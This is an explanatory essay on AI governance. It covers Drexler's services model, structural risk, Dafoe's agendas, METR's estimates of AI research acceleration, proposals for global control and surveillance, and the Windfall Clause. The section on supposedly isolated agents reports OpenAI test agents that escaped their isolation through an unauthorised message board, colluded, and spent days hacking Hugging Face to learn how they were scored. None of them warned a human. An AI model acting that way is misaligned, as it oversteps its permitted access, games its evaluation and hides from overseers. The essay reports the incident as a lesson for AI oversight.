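Ngo was less sure. A company has little reason to keep a chief executive who can't improve on an AI's advice. It might eventually combine its separate AI systems and give the combined system an open-ended goal, such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

Drexler also conceded that people would probably build general, self-improving agents unless somebody prevented it. According to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019), he hoped that superhuman services would already be widespread by then, so people could use them to detect a rogue agent and plan how to contain it. Unlike Bostrom's superintelligence, which arrives in a world of unaided humans, Drexler's would arrive in one that already has comparable abilities. This hope depends on the services coming first, and on somebody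 paying to put the defences in place before they are needed.

Branwen and Drexler were both partly right. AI companies now sell agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes this to business sense and user demand, much as Branwen expected. A single language model can also translate, write code and hold a conversation, which weakens Drexler's case for building general ability out of specialised parts. But companies run many copies of the same model on separate, limited jobs, which looks more like a set of services than one agent with a long-term plan.

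### Accidents, misuse and structure

If many people will own many AI systems, making each system safe may not be enough. Dafoe had distinguished accident risk, in which an AI system does something its makers didn't intend, from systemic risk, which comes from the way many actors and systems interact. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, developed this into three perspectives:

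| Perspective | Question it raises | Example | Typical remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | Did the system behave as intended? | A self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes | More reliable and understandable systems |
| Misuse | Did someone use it unethically? | A criminal uses AI to write fraudulent messages | Restricted access, punishment |
| Structure | Did the technology push people towards harmful choices? | AI makes each side in a crisis more afraid of a surprise attack | Shared rules and institutions |

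The first two perspectives focus on the last step before the harm, where a single engineer or criminal could have acted differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare structural risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set the snow moving. On one well-known account of the First World War, for example, European railways worked as intended, but their timetables were so tightly linked that governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Historians still disagree about how much this mattered.

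Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main AI example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each country being able to retaliate after an attack. Submarines are useful for this because they are hard to find, but AI could make them easier to find by combining data from many sensors.

A simple model shows why this is dangerous. Suppose two nuclear powers are in a crisis and neither wants a war. If the other side attacks first, a country suffers a loss of 100. If it attacks first itself, it suffers a loss of L from whatever weapons the other side has left. If nobody attacks, it loses nothing. A country that thinks the other will attack with probability p therefore expects to lose 100p by waiting, and attacking looks better only if

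100p > L

While submarines are well hidden, an attacker can destroy few of them, so L might be 95. A country would then have to be more than 95% sure of an attack before it struck first. Suppose both countries acquire AI that can find most of the other's submarines, and L falls to 30. Each then has a reason to strike first if it is more than 30% sure of an attack. Each government also knows that the other has more reason to attack, which makes it more suspicious. If both put the risk of an attack at 40%, each now has a reason to strike, although both would have waited when the submarines were well hidden.

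In this example the software did what its designers wanted, and both governments used it to defend themselves. The war itself might not involve any AI. One country could give up its tracking software, but the other couldn't easily confirm this and might remain just as afraid.

Structure also affects how people build AI. In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, although commentators had at first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they worried that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

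The Uber case is also an accident, so the categories overlap. Almost any accident has some incentive behind it, and a category that covered every incentive would explain very little. Zwetsloot and Dafoe partly avoid this problem by offering structure as an additional way to look at risk. This perspective is most useful where changing one person's behaviour would barely change the danger.

They concluded that AI policy needed historians and social scientists, who study how wars and segregation can come about without anyone necessarily wanting them. They also concluded that it needed agreements between countries, because a government can't remove an international danger by regulating its own companies. They cited the Montreal Protocol on ozone and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty as evidence that rivals can reach such agreements. The missile treaty is the less encouraging example, since the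 United States withdrew from it in 2002.

### Three pictures of advanced AI

In an essay published in September 2020, Dafoe compared three perspectives on advanced AI. The superintelligence perspective focuses on an AI agent far more capable than humans. The ecology perspective focuses on a diverse world of AI systems, some like agents and others like services or companies. Dafoe cited Drexler's services as one version of this and Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* as another. In Hanson's book, software copies of human minds displace people economically without any single moment of takeover. In the third perspective, AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, that changes wages, markets and armies even if no individual system is very powerful.

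Each picture gives a policymaker different work:

| Picture | Main worry | What to do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | One system escapes human control | Fund research on alignment, and make sure leading developers have time to use it |
| Ecology of AI systems | Many systems interact badly, or gradually push humans aside | Monitor how systems affect one another, and give humans a secure legal and economic position |
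| General-purpose technology | AI increases inequality, repression or the risk of war | Adapt taxation, competition law, civil liberties and arms control |

The two views also differ on timing. If one agent might take over, its makers have to solve the control problem before they switch it on. In a world of many less powerful systems, regulators can learn from failures and change the rules. Ngo describes Drexler's approach to safety in much the same way.

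Dafoe thought the three pictures were compatible, and that someone who worried mainly about superintelligence still needed the other two. Ordinary AI could damage relations between governments long before a superintelligence arrived, and those governments would then have to manage its arrival. This seems right, but it doesn't settle what a government with a limited budget should do first. That depends largely on how suddenly AI improves, which was already the central disagreement between Bostrom and his critics.

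The ecological picture has since become more popular. In January 2026, *My agents are working. Are yours?*, an issue of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI, described Drexler's recent work as a shift from singular systems to an ecology that needs institutions to direct it. Clark expected the internet to become an ecology too, with humans, data-collecting programs and AI agents competing in it. Some people were already trying to make the internet less hospitable to certain kinds of AI.

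### One or many humans, one or many machines

Computer scientists were making a similar shift. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) surveyed 29 technical research directions and asked how each might help prevent human extinction. They were interested in "prepotent" AI, which would change the world at least as much as humanity has and which humans could not stop. They argued that a system might threaten human survival without being generally intelligent, or even as intelligent as a human.

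They organised the research by who delegates work to whom:

| | One AI system | Several AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| **One human or organisation** | Single/single: a company wants its assistant to follow instructions (12 directions) | Single/multi: a company runs a team of agents (8 directions) |
| **Several humans or organisations** | Multi/single: countries share control of one system (5 directions) | Multi/multi: rival countries each have systems that affect one another (4 directions) |

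The control problem in *Superintelligence* is mostly a single/single problem, in which one sponsor wants one machine to obey. Solving it completely would not prevent the nuclear crisis above, in which each government's software obeys perfectly. That crisis belongs in the multi/multi box, as does most of what Dafoe called AI politics.

Critch and Krueger also describe social conditions that make a disaster more likely, including unsafe races between developers, machines displacing people from the economy, and people losing abilities because they rely on AI. Engineers could work on some of these problems. One research direction in their paper, "shareable execution control", would let several parties jointly decide whether a program runs. Two governments that didn't trust each other might be able to use such a program, even if neither would accept one controlled by the other.

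The multi/multi box has the fewest entries. The survey was not meant to divide effort evenly, but Dafoe's agenda has a similar gap, with the least space given to ideal governance. In both cases, researchers wrote more about controlling a machine or describing a conflict than about what the parties should build together.

### Is capability spreading or concentrating?

By late 2026 the world looked more like an ecology of many AI systems than a single superintelligence. Several firms had models at or near the frontier, and the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, were only some months behind. Developers also ran AI agents in large teams.

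But a lead of a few months can grow if the leader starts to move faster than everyone else. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic studying whether its research was speeding up. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, came out the following month and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR reviewed internal data on performance, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees.

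*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain it. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without that help. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year.

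The size of the effect is uncertain. The main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on it were rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Well-specified tasks are also the easiest to score, so progress on messier work may have been slower.

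This is close to the process Drexler described, in which AI takes over more and more of AI research without any one machine having to redesign itself. Power may still not stay dispersed. Drexler warned that if proprietary tools sharply accelerated progress, wide gaps could open between competitors and concentrate the strongest capabilities in a leader. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide to his work, lists important questions he says little about, including economic concentration, which could result if very large models leave only a few companies able to compete.

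Whether a company widens its lead by speeding up depends on how fast its rivals are moving. Suppose a company is six months ahead of its rival at their current pace. If it doubles its speed and its rival does not, after a year it will be ahead by 18 months of progress at the original pace. If both double their speed, the leader keeps the same advantage in capability, but the rival needs only three months to reach the leader's present level.

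METR studied only Anthropic in this depth, so we can't tell from its estimate which of these is happening. Other companies also use AI in their research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", so it evidently thinks it knows something useful that its competitors don't. The secrecy also makes it harder for governments and rivals to find out whether one project is pulling ahead. In the race model, how careful a team is depends partly on how big it thinks the lead is.

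A government that waits for clear proof of a risk from AI may find out about it late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for automated research.

### Agents that were supposed to be isolated

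Even within one company, many agents together can create a danger that is hard to see in any one of them. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing many agents on cybersecurity tasks in environments meant to be isolated. The agents found a way to communicate on an unauthorised message board, and many of them spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had been in contact and about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test. A few considered warning a human, but METR found no evidence that any tried.

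The incident was an accident in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense, because OpenAI didn't intend it. It also shows why they wanted people to look beyond the individual system. The message board let agents build on one another's work, so testing one agent alone might not have revealed what the group would do. In Critch and Krueger's terms, this was a single/multi problem, with one company in charge of many systems.

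This case is also a warning about relying on AI systems to police one another. Drexler argued that developers could prevent collusion by using diverse systems, giving them competing roles and controlling how they communicate. The agents here all came from one developer and were working on similar tasks, and the barriers between them failed. His advice may still be sound, but a company relying on it has to check that its agents really are separate.

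## Where the early agendas still allowed centralised control

The Oxford researchers no longer pictured one project building one superintelligence, but they didn't rule out centralised control. In the same documents where they called for shared benefits and the study of many actors, they accepted that somebody might have to take control of AI development everywhere, or even of the whole world, to prevent a catastrophe.

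### Emergency powers for the world

Bostrom and colleagues allow for centralised control most plainly in the desideratum they call conditional stabilization, which calls for drastic measures if, and only if, countries' failure to coordinate would otherwise end in catastrophe. These measures might include establishing a singleton or intensive global surveillance, or strictly suppressing dangerous technology or scientific knowledge.

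One danger discussed in the early agendas was a "doomsday device", a weapon that could destroy humanity and would be cheap to build once people knew how. Superintelligence might help someone discover such a weapon. An agreement among most countries wouldn't be enough, because a single group outside it could build the weapon. Another danger was a reckless race between AI developers.

Some of the preparation they recommend is mild, such as having scholars study world government and governments practise on the coordination problems they already have. But they also suggest that it could be right to prefer paths of AI development that give some actor a decisive strategic advantage, which the actor could use to stabilise the world if necessary. They therefore treat such an advantage as a possible safeguard as well as the danger described in *Superintelligence*, where its holder could impose its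 goals on everyone.

The desideratum of speed and decisiveness in "Public Policy and Superintelligent AI: A Vector Field Approach" also favours centralised control. The paper argues that during a transition to superintelligence, it should be possible to change constitutions quickly and impose global rules much faster than countries usually negotiate and ratify treaties. One authority could do this more easily than nearly 200 governments. The paper's alternative is to slow AI down until ordinary politics can keep up. This suits a world of many states better, but slowing AI everywhere requires either very broad agreement or someone who can stop the countries that refuse.

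Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether the body that governs the transition should be centralised or distributed. They don't recommend a singleton outright, and they want to avoid concentrating power more than necessary. But it is hard to judge how much is necessary, because nobody can observe the catastrophe that would have happened without drastic measures.

### Security, autonomy and a world hegemon

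Dafoe sees the same problem as part of the tension between security and autonomy. He thinks cooperation among several powers might be enough to keep the world safe, but also that safety "may require concentration of power and authority". He therefore wants researchers to look for the arrangement that infringes least on autonomy, and to ask whether AI itself could make less intrusive arrangements possible.

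Any such institution would have to resist both a would-be dictator and a majority that wanted to oppress everyone else. Dafoe lists methods countries already use, including free elections, independent courts, divided powers and federalism. It isn't clear how well these would work for a world government, which would have no foreign rivals to check it.

He also considers solutions that don't involve a shared institution. One side in an AI race might form a coalition too strong for anyone to oppose, or one or more racers might "stabilise" the world unilaterally. He therefore considers the desirable properties of a world hegemon, a power that dominates all others. His pages on ideal governance discuss safeguards for institutions in general but not how anyone would hold a hegemon to them, even though a power able to shut down every dangerous project could probably also ignore a court.

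### Four models of third-party control

Countries could instead hand some control to an institution that none of them owns. Dafoe sketches four models, each stronger than the last. An invented case, in which a country secretly tries to train a forbidden AI system, shows how they differ:

| Model | What the institution does | What happens in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety agency | Sets and administers safety standards | If other countries find out, they can point to the rule it broke |
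| 2. "WTO" or "IAEA" | Also verifies compliance, rules on violations and authorises sanctions | Inspectors report the project, and other countries may punish it |
| 3. Enforcement agency | Has enough power to enforce the rules itself | The agency shuts the project down |
| 4. Atomic Development Authority | Controls the dangerous technology and has a monopoly on it | The country should lack the means to start |

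Dafoe named the second model after the World Trade Organization, which can authorise countries to retaliate in trade disputes, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities.

He thought the first model was feasible and almost certainly worth pursuing, because countries can't tell who is complying until they agree on what compliance means. The second also needs quick and reliable verification, which he expected to be hard for AI. The third needs an agency that can coerce even the strongest country. The fourth goes further, with a global AI project that the great powers don't control and that has a monopoly on a technology of great military value.

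The fourth model is named after a real proposal. In March 1946 an American committee associated with Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international Atomic Development Authority, and in June Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations. The authority would own or manage the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry, starting with the uranium mines, and license and inspect the rest. Baruch added that no country should be able to veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

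Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to admit foreign inspectors and abandon its own bomb programme while the Americans still had bombs, and it expected the United States and its allies to outvote it. It proposed that countries ban and destroy nuclear weapons first and deal with controls afterwards, but the United States refused to give up its bombs before it could inspect other countries. In December, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan never took effect, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

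Each side wanted the other to give up its advantage first. An authority for AI would face the same dispute over timing, and it would also have to control something much easier to hide. Uranium has to be mined, and enriching it for a bomb takes a large industrial plant. A trained AI model is a computer file, so a country could hand it over and keep a copy. The advanced chips needed to train and run such models are probably the closest equivalent to uranium, but a country that gave them up would also lose much of their ordinary economic value.

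### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The strongest argument for considering such an extreme transfer of power is in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019), which covers technology in general. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black one only by luck.

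Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" discusses what might have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Fortunately, a bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. If it had needed only a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass, Szilard would have had to tell other physicists why they should stop publishing, which would have spread the secret. Governments could have closed physics departments or confiscated glass, but someone would eventually have rediscovered the method.

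Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use a weapon capable of destroying a city, even if they were sure to be caught. In a world of 7.6 billion people, that is more than 7,600 people.

The hypothesis holds that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

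- States can't reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something highly illegal.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when vital security interests are at stake.
- People and governments have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

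Nuclear weapons that are easy to make are one kind of vulnerability. A technology could also give a few powerful states a strong reason to attack first, and Bostrom mentions AI as a possible source of this danger. Or it could give millions of people a reason to do something that benefits each of them slightly but is disastrous in total, like a much worse version of global warming.

He considers several milder remedies and finds them too limited. For example, governments might try to reduce the number of people who want to cause mass destruction. But nobody knows how many such people it would take to cause a disaster. Suppose the number could be anywhere from one to a million, with every order of magnitude equally likely. Halving the number of would-be destroyers then lowers the chance of disaster by only

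log 2 ÷ log 1,000,000 ≈ 5 percentage points

Bostrom himself suggests a reduction of 5% or 10%.

Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" concludes that general protection against technologies that could devastate civilisation would require extremely effective preventive policing to stop individuals from using them destructively, and strong global governance to stop states from doing so. To show what the policing might involve, Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a device around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings and alerts officers to suspicious behaviour, and they can send the police or a drone.

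Bostrom estimates that monitoring everyone would take less than 1% of world output if it cost $140 per person per year. For 7.6 billion people, the total would be about $1.06 trillion. That was 0.8% of the world economy in 2017 after adjusting for price differences between countries, or 1.3% at market exchange rates.

Bostrom also doubts that the world could safely wait for a specific threat before acting. During the Cold War, both superpowers knew that nuclear war could destroy them. Getting rid of most of their weapons would have greatly reduced the danger and saved more than ten trillion dollars, but decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. A new vulnerability might leave only days or hours to respond. He therefore discusses building a surveillance system in advance without using it to its full extent.

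Bostrom's hypothesis doesn't require the global authority to be democratic. He writes that it would theoretically be enough for one superpower to become so dominant that it could impose a solution on everyone else in a sufficiently dire emergency. Such a superpower would be close to the hegemon Dafoe had asked about a year earlier.

### A remedy that could become permanent

Bostrom concedes that a surveillance system able to prevent every catastrophe could also prevent every rebellion. A despotic government could use it to protect itself, and if a harmful ideology took over a world government, political progress might end for good. He describes a surveillance system kept in reserve as "turnkey totalitarianism".

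He replies that engineers might design the system to work only with the permission of several independent parties, and to reveal only the information each official needed. He adds that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic, and that even an increased risk of tyranny might be worth accepting. He doesn't claim to have settled whether the benefits outweigh the dangers.

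Much depends on how permanent each outcome would be. Bostrom deliberately sets the threshold for devastation well below extinction, because people would accept a lot of surveillance to avoid losing whole regions. But a civilisation that loses 15% of its people can recover, and one under a perfectly secure tyranny may never do so. Suppose a control system would prevent devastation with probability v but become a permanent tyranny with probability t, and the tyranny would be k times as bad. Setting aside its other effects, the system is worth building only if

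v > kt

If t is 5% and the tyranny would be four times as bad as the devastation, the system has to prevent a devastation that had more than a 20% chance of happening. The case for the system is much stronger for threats that would kill everyone.

The holder of an emergency power could also use it by mistake. Bostrom describes a "unilateralist's curse", in which an unwise action becomes likely when many people can each take it alone. Suppose five governments could each stabilise the world by force, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that force is needed. The chance that at least one acts needlessly is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Requiring them to agree would reduce this danger but bring back the slow negotiations that emergency powers are supposed to avoid.

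In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that intrusive policing could also create some of the people it is meant to catch. He names this effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of would-be destroyers, and that reducing it would therefore make the world safer.

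A novel is weak evidence for this, although the mechanism is plausible. The effect might also be small. If halving the number of would-be destroyers lowers the risk by only about five percentage points, doubling the number should raise it by about the same amount. Ćirković also proposes mapping possible technologies so that governments can find the dangerous ones in advance and leave them undeveloped. This would be less oppressive than watching everybody, but would-be destroyers might also use a good map to find dangerous technologies.

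Robin Hanson questions how much weight to give such scenarios. In a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he notes that people often warn that small groups are becoming able to do more damage, but says he has yet to see data showing this. He also worries that "bad cases make bad law", meaning that people reason poorly about policy when they focus on unlikely extremes. Bostrom doesn't claim that the world is already vulnerable, so the lack of data doesn't refute him, but it does make a Panopticon harder to justify now.

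Supporters of global surveillance for AI also have to get their policy through governments. Perry and Uuk (2019), in *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process*, trace such proposals to at least 2009, when Carl Shulman suggested a global regime to watch for rogue projects. Ben Goertzel later suggested that a limited AI could do the watching. Perry and Uuk ask whether such a policy would still do what its designers intended after going through a legislature and the agencies implementing it, and whether its mission would expand over time. Bostrom's argument supports surveillance only for acts that nearly everyone condemns, but an official could use the same cameras to enforce any law.

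### One institution or many

International organisations already provide some evidence about centralised power, though on a much smaller scale. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, used the history of trade, environmental and other agreements to ask whether one global body should oversee AI. They compared the options on six points:

| Consideration | An example from history | What it favours |
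|---|---|---|
| Political power | The WTO is so influential that environmental treaties avoid trade measures that might conflict with its rules | Centralisation |
| Efficiency and participation | Hundreds of overlapping environmental agreements are costly to join and attend, especially for poorer countries | Centralisation |
| Slowness and brittleness | The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and eight more to enter into force | Decentralisation |
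| Breadth or depth | Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join | Decentralisation |
| Choice of forum | Rich countries moved talks on intellectual property to bodies that suited them, but campaigners got a ban on landmines by starting a new forum | Depends |
| Coordination | The Montreal Protocol encouraged substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals that warmed the climate, but separate trade treaties gradually merged into the WTO | Depends |

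The slowness of international negotiations complicates the case for centralisation. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26%. In the round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree to a cut of 38%. Cihon and colleagues expected negotiations over AI to be especially slow because a few countries hold most of the technology and companies know much more about it than governments do.

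A global institution that every country helps to design is unlikely to act quickly and decisively. A superpower or a small coalition could act faster, but people elsewhere would have less reason to accept its authority. The early agendas called for an authority that was both quick and widely acceptable, and the history of treaties suggests that this combination is rare.

A central body can also be brittle. Lobbyists have a single target, and if a flagship institution fails, governments may lose confidence in later, better proposals. Cihon and colleagues warned that locking in a badly designed institution could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". To reduce this risk, they suggested regular renegotiation and sunset clauses, under which rules expire unless countries renew them. A sunset clause could suit an emergency power, but only if somebody can make the holder give up the power.

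Their advice for 2020 was to watch the existing patchwork of organisations before deciding. Researchers should track whether the organisations contradicted one another, worked together and filled the gaps between them. This approach is sensible for problems such as self-driving car safety, where mistakes become visible and countries can correct them. It is less reassuring for the sudden catastrophes Bostrom describes, because the first clear sign that the patchwork has failed could come too late.

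### Who should build AGI?

By 2025 the debate about centralisation often concerned who should develop artificial general intelligence. Some wanted an American "Manhattan Project", named after the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Others wanted an international project modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, or on Intelsat, a consortium founded in 1964 to run a worldwide system of communications satellites.

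Forethought published a proposal, with draft treaty text, for an Intelsat-style AGI project. Its author thinks most of the benefit would come from giving the project a monopoly on developing AGI, in law or in practice, and from making it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship. Of the recent proposals, this is the closest to Dafoe's fourth model. It still differs from an Atomic Development Authority if the leading country is a powerful member of the project, as in the original Intelsat. That arrangement is easier for the leading country to accept, but it gives weaker countries less protection from that country.

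A purely national project has no third party, so it fits none of the four models and is closer to Dafoe's idea of unilateral stabilisation. In his 2025 paper on open global investment, Bostrom doubts that even the country's own citizens would control such a project. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew of the original Manhattan Project, and Vice President Harry Truman learned of it only after President Roosevelt died. AGI could also automate policing, propaganda and military work, which would make it useful for a coup.

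He is also sceptical of a project run by the United Nations. Governments and investors who already have power would have little reason to support it, and international organisations are often too slow to run a competitive AI laboratory. No international organisation was running a frontier project when he wrote.

Bostrom proposes that private companies develop AGI under government rules and that people everywhere be able to buy shares, an arrangement he calls "basically the status quo". He had made the strongest argument for global control, but was now defending a system that relies on property rights, partly because he thought it could be in place soon enough.

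The proposal could still concentrate a great deal of power. In one version, the host government helps a single company gain a large lead, for instance by restricting its competitors' access to advanced chips. Foreign governments could buy shares, perhaps up to 20% per country, but some shares might carry far more votes than others. In Bostrom's example, one class of share carries one vote and another carries 1,000. If 1% of the shares were of the second class, their holders would have 91% of the votes. He says that ideally both votes and profits should be spread widely, but a company could share its profits with the world and leave control to its founders.

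This doesn't match any of Dafoe's models either, since the host government makes the safety rules and can halt development. Bostrom includes some protection against that government. The company could place data centres in several countries, which could seize them if the host broke its promises. He also mentions a technical system that would let a certain number of parties, acting together, remotely disable important AI hardware. This would give outsiders a little of the enforcement power in Dafoe's third model without creating an agency to hold it.

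## The Windfall Clause: how the promise would work

The Windfall Clause is a binding promise, made in advance, by an AI firm to donate part of its profits if they become extremely large. It would benefit even people who own no shares, whereas under Bostrom's 2025 plan for open investment, people would share in the profits of AI only if they, or someone acting for them, bought shares. Bostrom had suggested something similar to the clause in a paragraph of *Superintelligence*. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, including Dafoe and Flynn, who co-wrote the policy desiderata paper, turned the idea into a proposal with a payment schedule, a legal analysis and a choice of recipients. They weren't very confident that firms should adopt the clause, but thought it promising enough to investigate.

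### Who promises what to whom

A signatory is a firm that builds or uses, or is trying to build or use, AI capable of earning a windfall, though a university or a country could in principle sign too. O'Keefe and colleagues concentrate on private companies, which lead AI development and have duties to shareholders that complicate giving money away. The other party to the contract is a distributor, an organisation that receives the money and spends it or passes it on.

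A firm that signs may owe nothing for years, or perhaps forever. Each year it compares its pre-tax profit with gross world product (GWP), the world's total yearly economic output. It makes small payments once its profit passes 0.1% of GWP and large ones once it passes 1%, which O'Keefe and colleagues use as a rough definition of a windfall. They found no firm in history that had earned that much.

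An earlier and shorter paper, *The Windfall Clause* (2019), defined a windfall as profit that a firm couldn't earn without fundamental, economically transformative breakthroughs in AI. The numerical threshold is easier to apply, because a court can look up a profit figure but would struggle to decide how much of it came from a breakthrough. But the threshold counts profit from any source, so an oil company that signed could owe money without using any AI.

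### Why share, and why promise early

One motive for the clause is potential job loss. O'Keefe and colleagues expect AI to make the world much richer overall. But if machines could do nearly every job better and more cheaply than people, many people would be unable to earn a living, even if they retrained or tried harder. Poor countries might also lose the chance to develop by offering cheap factory labour, as richer ones did. Economists disagree about how likely any of this is, but the case for the clause requires only a real possibility, because a firm would owe large payments only if it became enormously profitable.

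Another motive is concern about wealth concentrating in a few firms and their owners, which Dafoe and Bostrom had also warned about. O'Keefe and colleagues add that when a system can apply what it learns from one task to another, whoever holds many kinds of data has an advantage. If skills transfer badly, each industry might instead have its own monopoly.

The payments might also make politics calmer, both within countries and between them. People who lost their jobs would have some money to live on and less reason to support drastic measures. An ordinary tax on the winning firm would mostly benefit citizens of its host country, and other governments would have to find their own way to tax or seize some of the gains. A promise to donate worldwide would give people in those countries a share from the start.

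Firms might agree to this because, as Bostrom had noted, the promise costs little while a windfall is unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues estimate the cost for a firm that in 2019 has a 1% chance of earning windfall profits from 2060 onwards, and would then owe $488.12 billion every year for ever. Money due in the distant future is worth less today, so they reduce each payment by 10% for every year of delay. The whole endless series is then worth

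$488.12 billion × 0.9⁴¹ ÷ 0.1 ≈ $64.9 billion

and a 1% chance of owing it costs about $649 million. The largest corporate cash donor of 2015, the drug company Gilead Sciences, gave $447 million that year.

Discounting at 10% usually means dividing by 1.1 for each year of delay instead of multiplying by 0.9. Dividing would raise the cost of the promise to about $1.08 billion. This amount is still modest for a large company, because it covers all future payments, while Gilead's figure is for a single year.

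If the firm waits until it has a 20% chance of reaching the same profits within ten years, the original method gives a cost of about $340 billion, more than 500 times as much. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore regarded the project as urgent.

*The Windfall Clause* also describes a company that offered to share its profits only after it had made them. Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, a mining company in the Belgian Congo, made huge profits from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government 100 million Belgian francs for social welfare. The governor refused because he didn't want to draw attention to the size of the profits. Since the company had promised nothing in advance, the people of the colony had no claim to the money.

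American cities that subsidise sports stadiums sometimes sign contracts that give the public a share if the owner later sells the team for a very high price. The Windfall Clause applies the same principle on a much larger scale.

### Six criteria for the payment rule

The windfall function is the rule that sets how much a signatory owes at each level of profit. O'Keefe and colleagues give six criteria for a good one and a simple example that roughly meets them:

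| Criterion | What it requires | How the example meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Outsiders can easily check whether a firm has paid what it owes | It uses brackets, like income tax, and published figures |
| Scale-sensitivity | Payments depend on the size of the world economy | The thresholds are percentages of GWP |
| Adequacy | Payments are in proportion to the problems they address | The rates rise to 20% and then 50% |
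| Pre-windfall commitment | Firms pay a little before they reach windfall profits | A 1% rate starts at a tenth of the windfall level |
| Incentive alignment | A firm is always better off earning more | The firm keeps at least half of each extra dollar |
| Competitiveness | Signatories can keep up with rivals that haven't signed | Only extraordinarily successful firms owe much |

Although the early payments are small, they give the firm and the distributor practice before larger sums are at stake. They are also evidence that the firm meant the promise to be binding, which would make it harder for the firm to deny that later.

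Adequacy and competitiveness conflict because a firm can't invest the money it donates. O'Keefe and colleagues address this by keeping payments low until a firm is far ahead of ordinary competitors. This works less well if two very large firms are competing with each other and only one has signed.

### The windfall function and two worked cases

Let x be a firm's yearly profit before tax, as a percentage of GWP, and let W be what it owes, also as a percentage of GWP. The example function is then:

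| Profit (x) | Rate on profit within the bracket | Total owed (W) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | 0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | 0.01 × (x − 0.1) |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | 0.009 + 0.2 × (x − 1) |
| Above 10% | 50% | 1.809 + 0.5 × (x − 10) |

Each constant is the amount the firm owes on the lower brackets. For example, 0.009 is 1% of the 0.9 percentage points between 0.1% and 1%.

Take a firm with a profit of 2% of GWP. It owes nothing on the first 0.1 points, 1% of the next 0.9 and 20% of the last 1:

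W = 0 + 0.009 + 0.2 = 0.209% of GWP

This is about a tenth of its profit.

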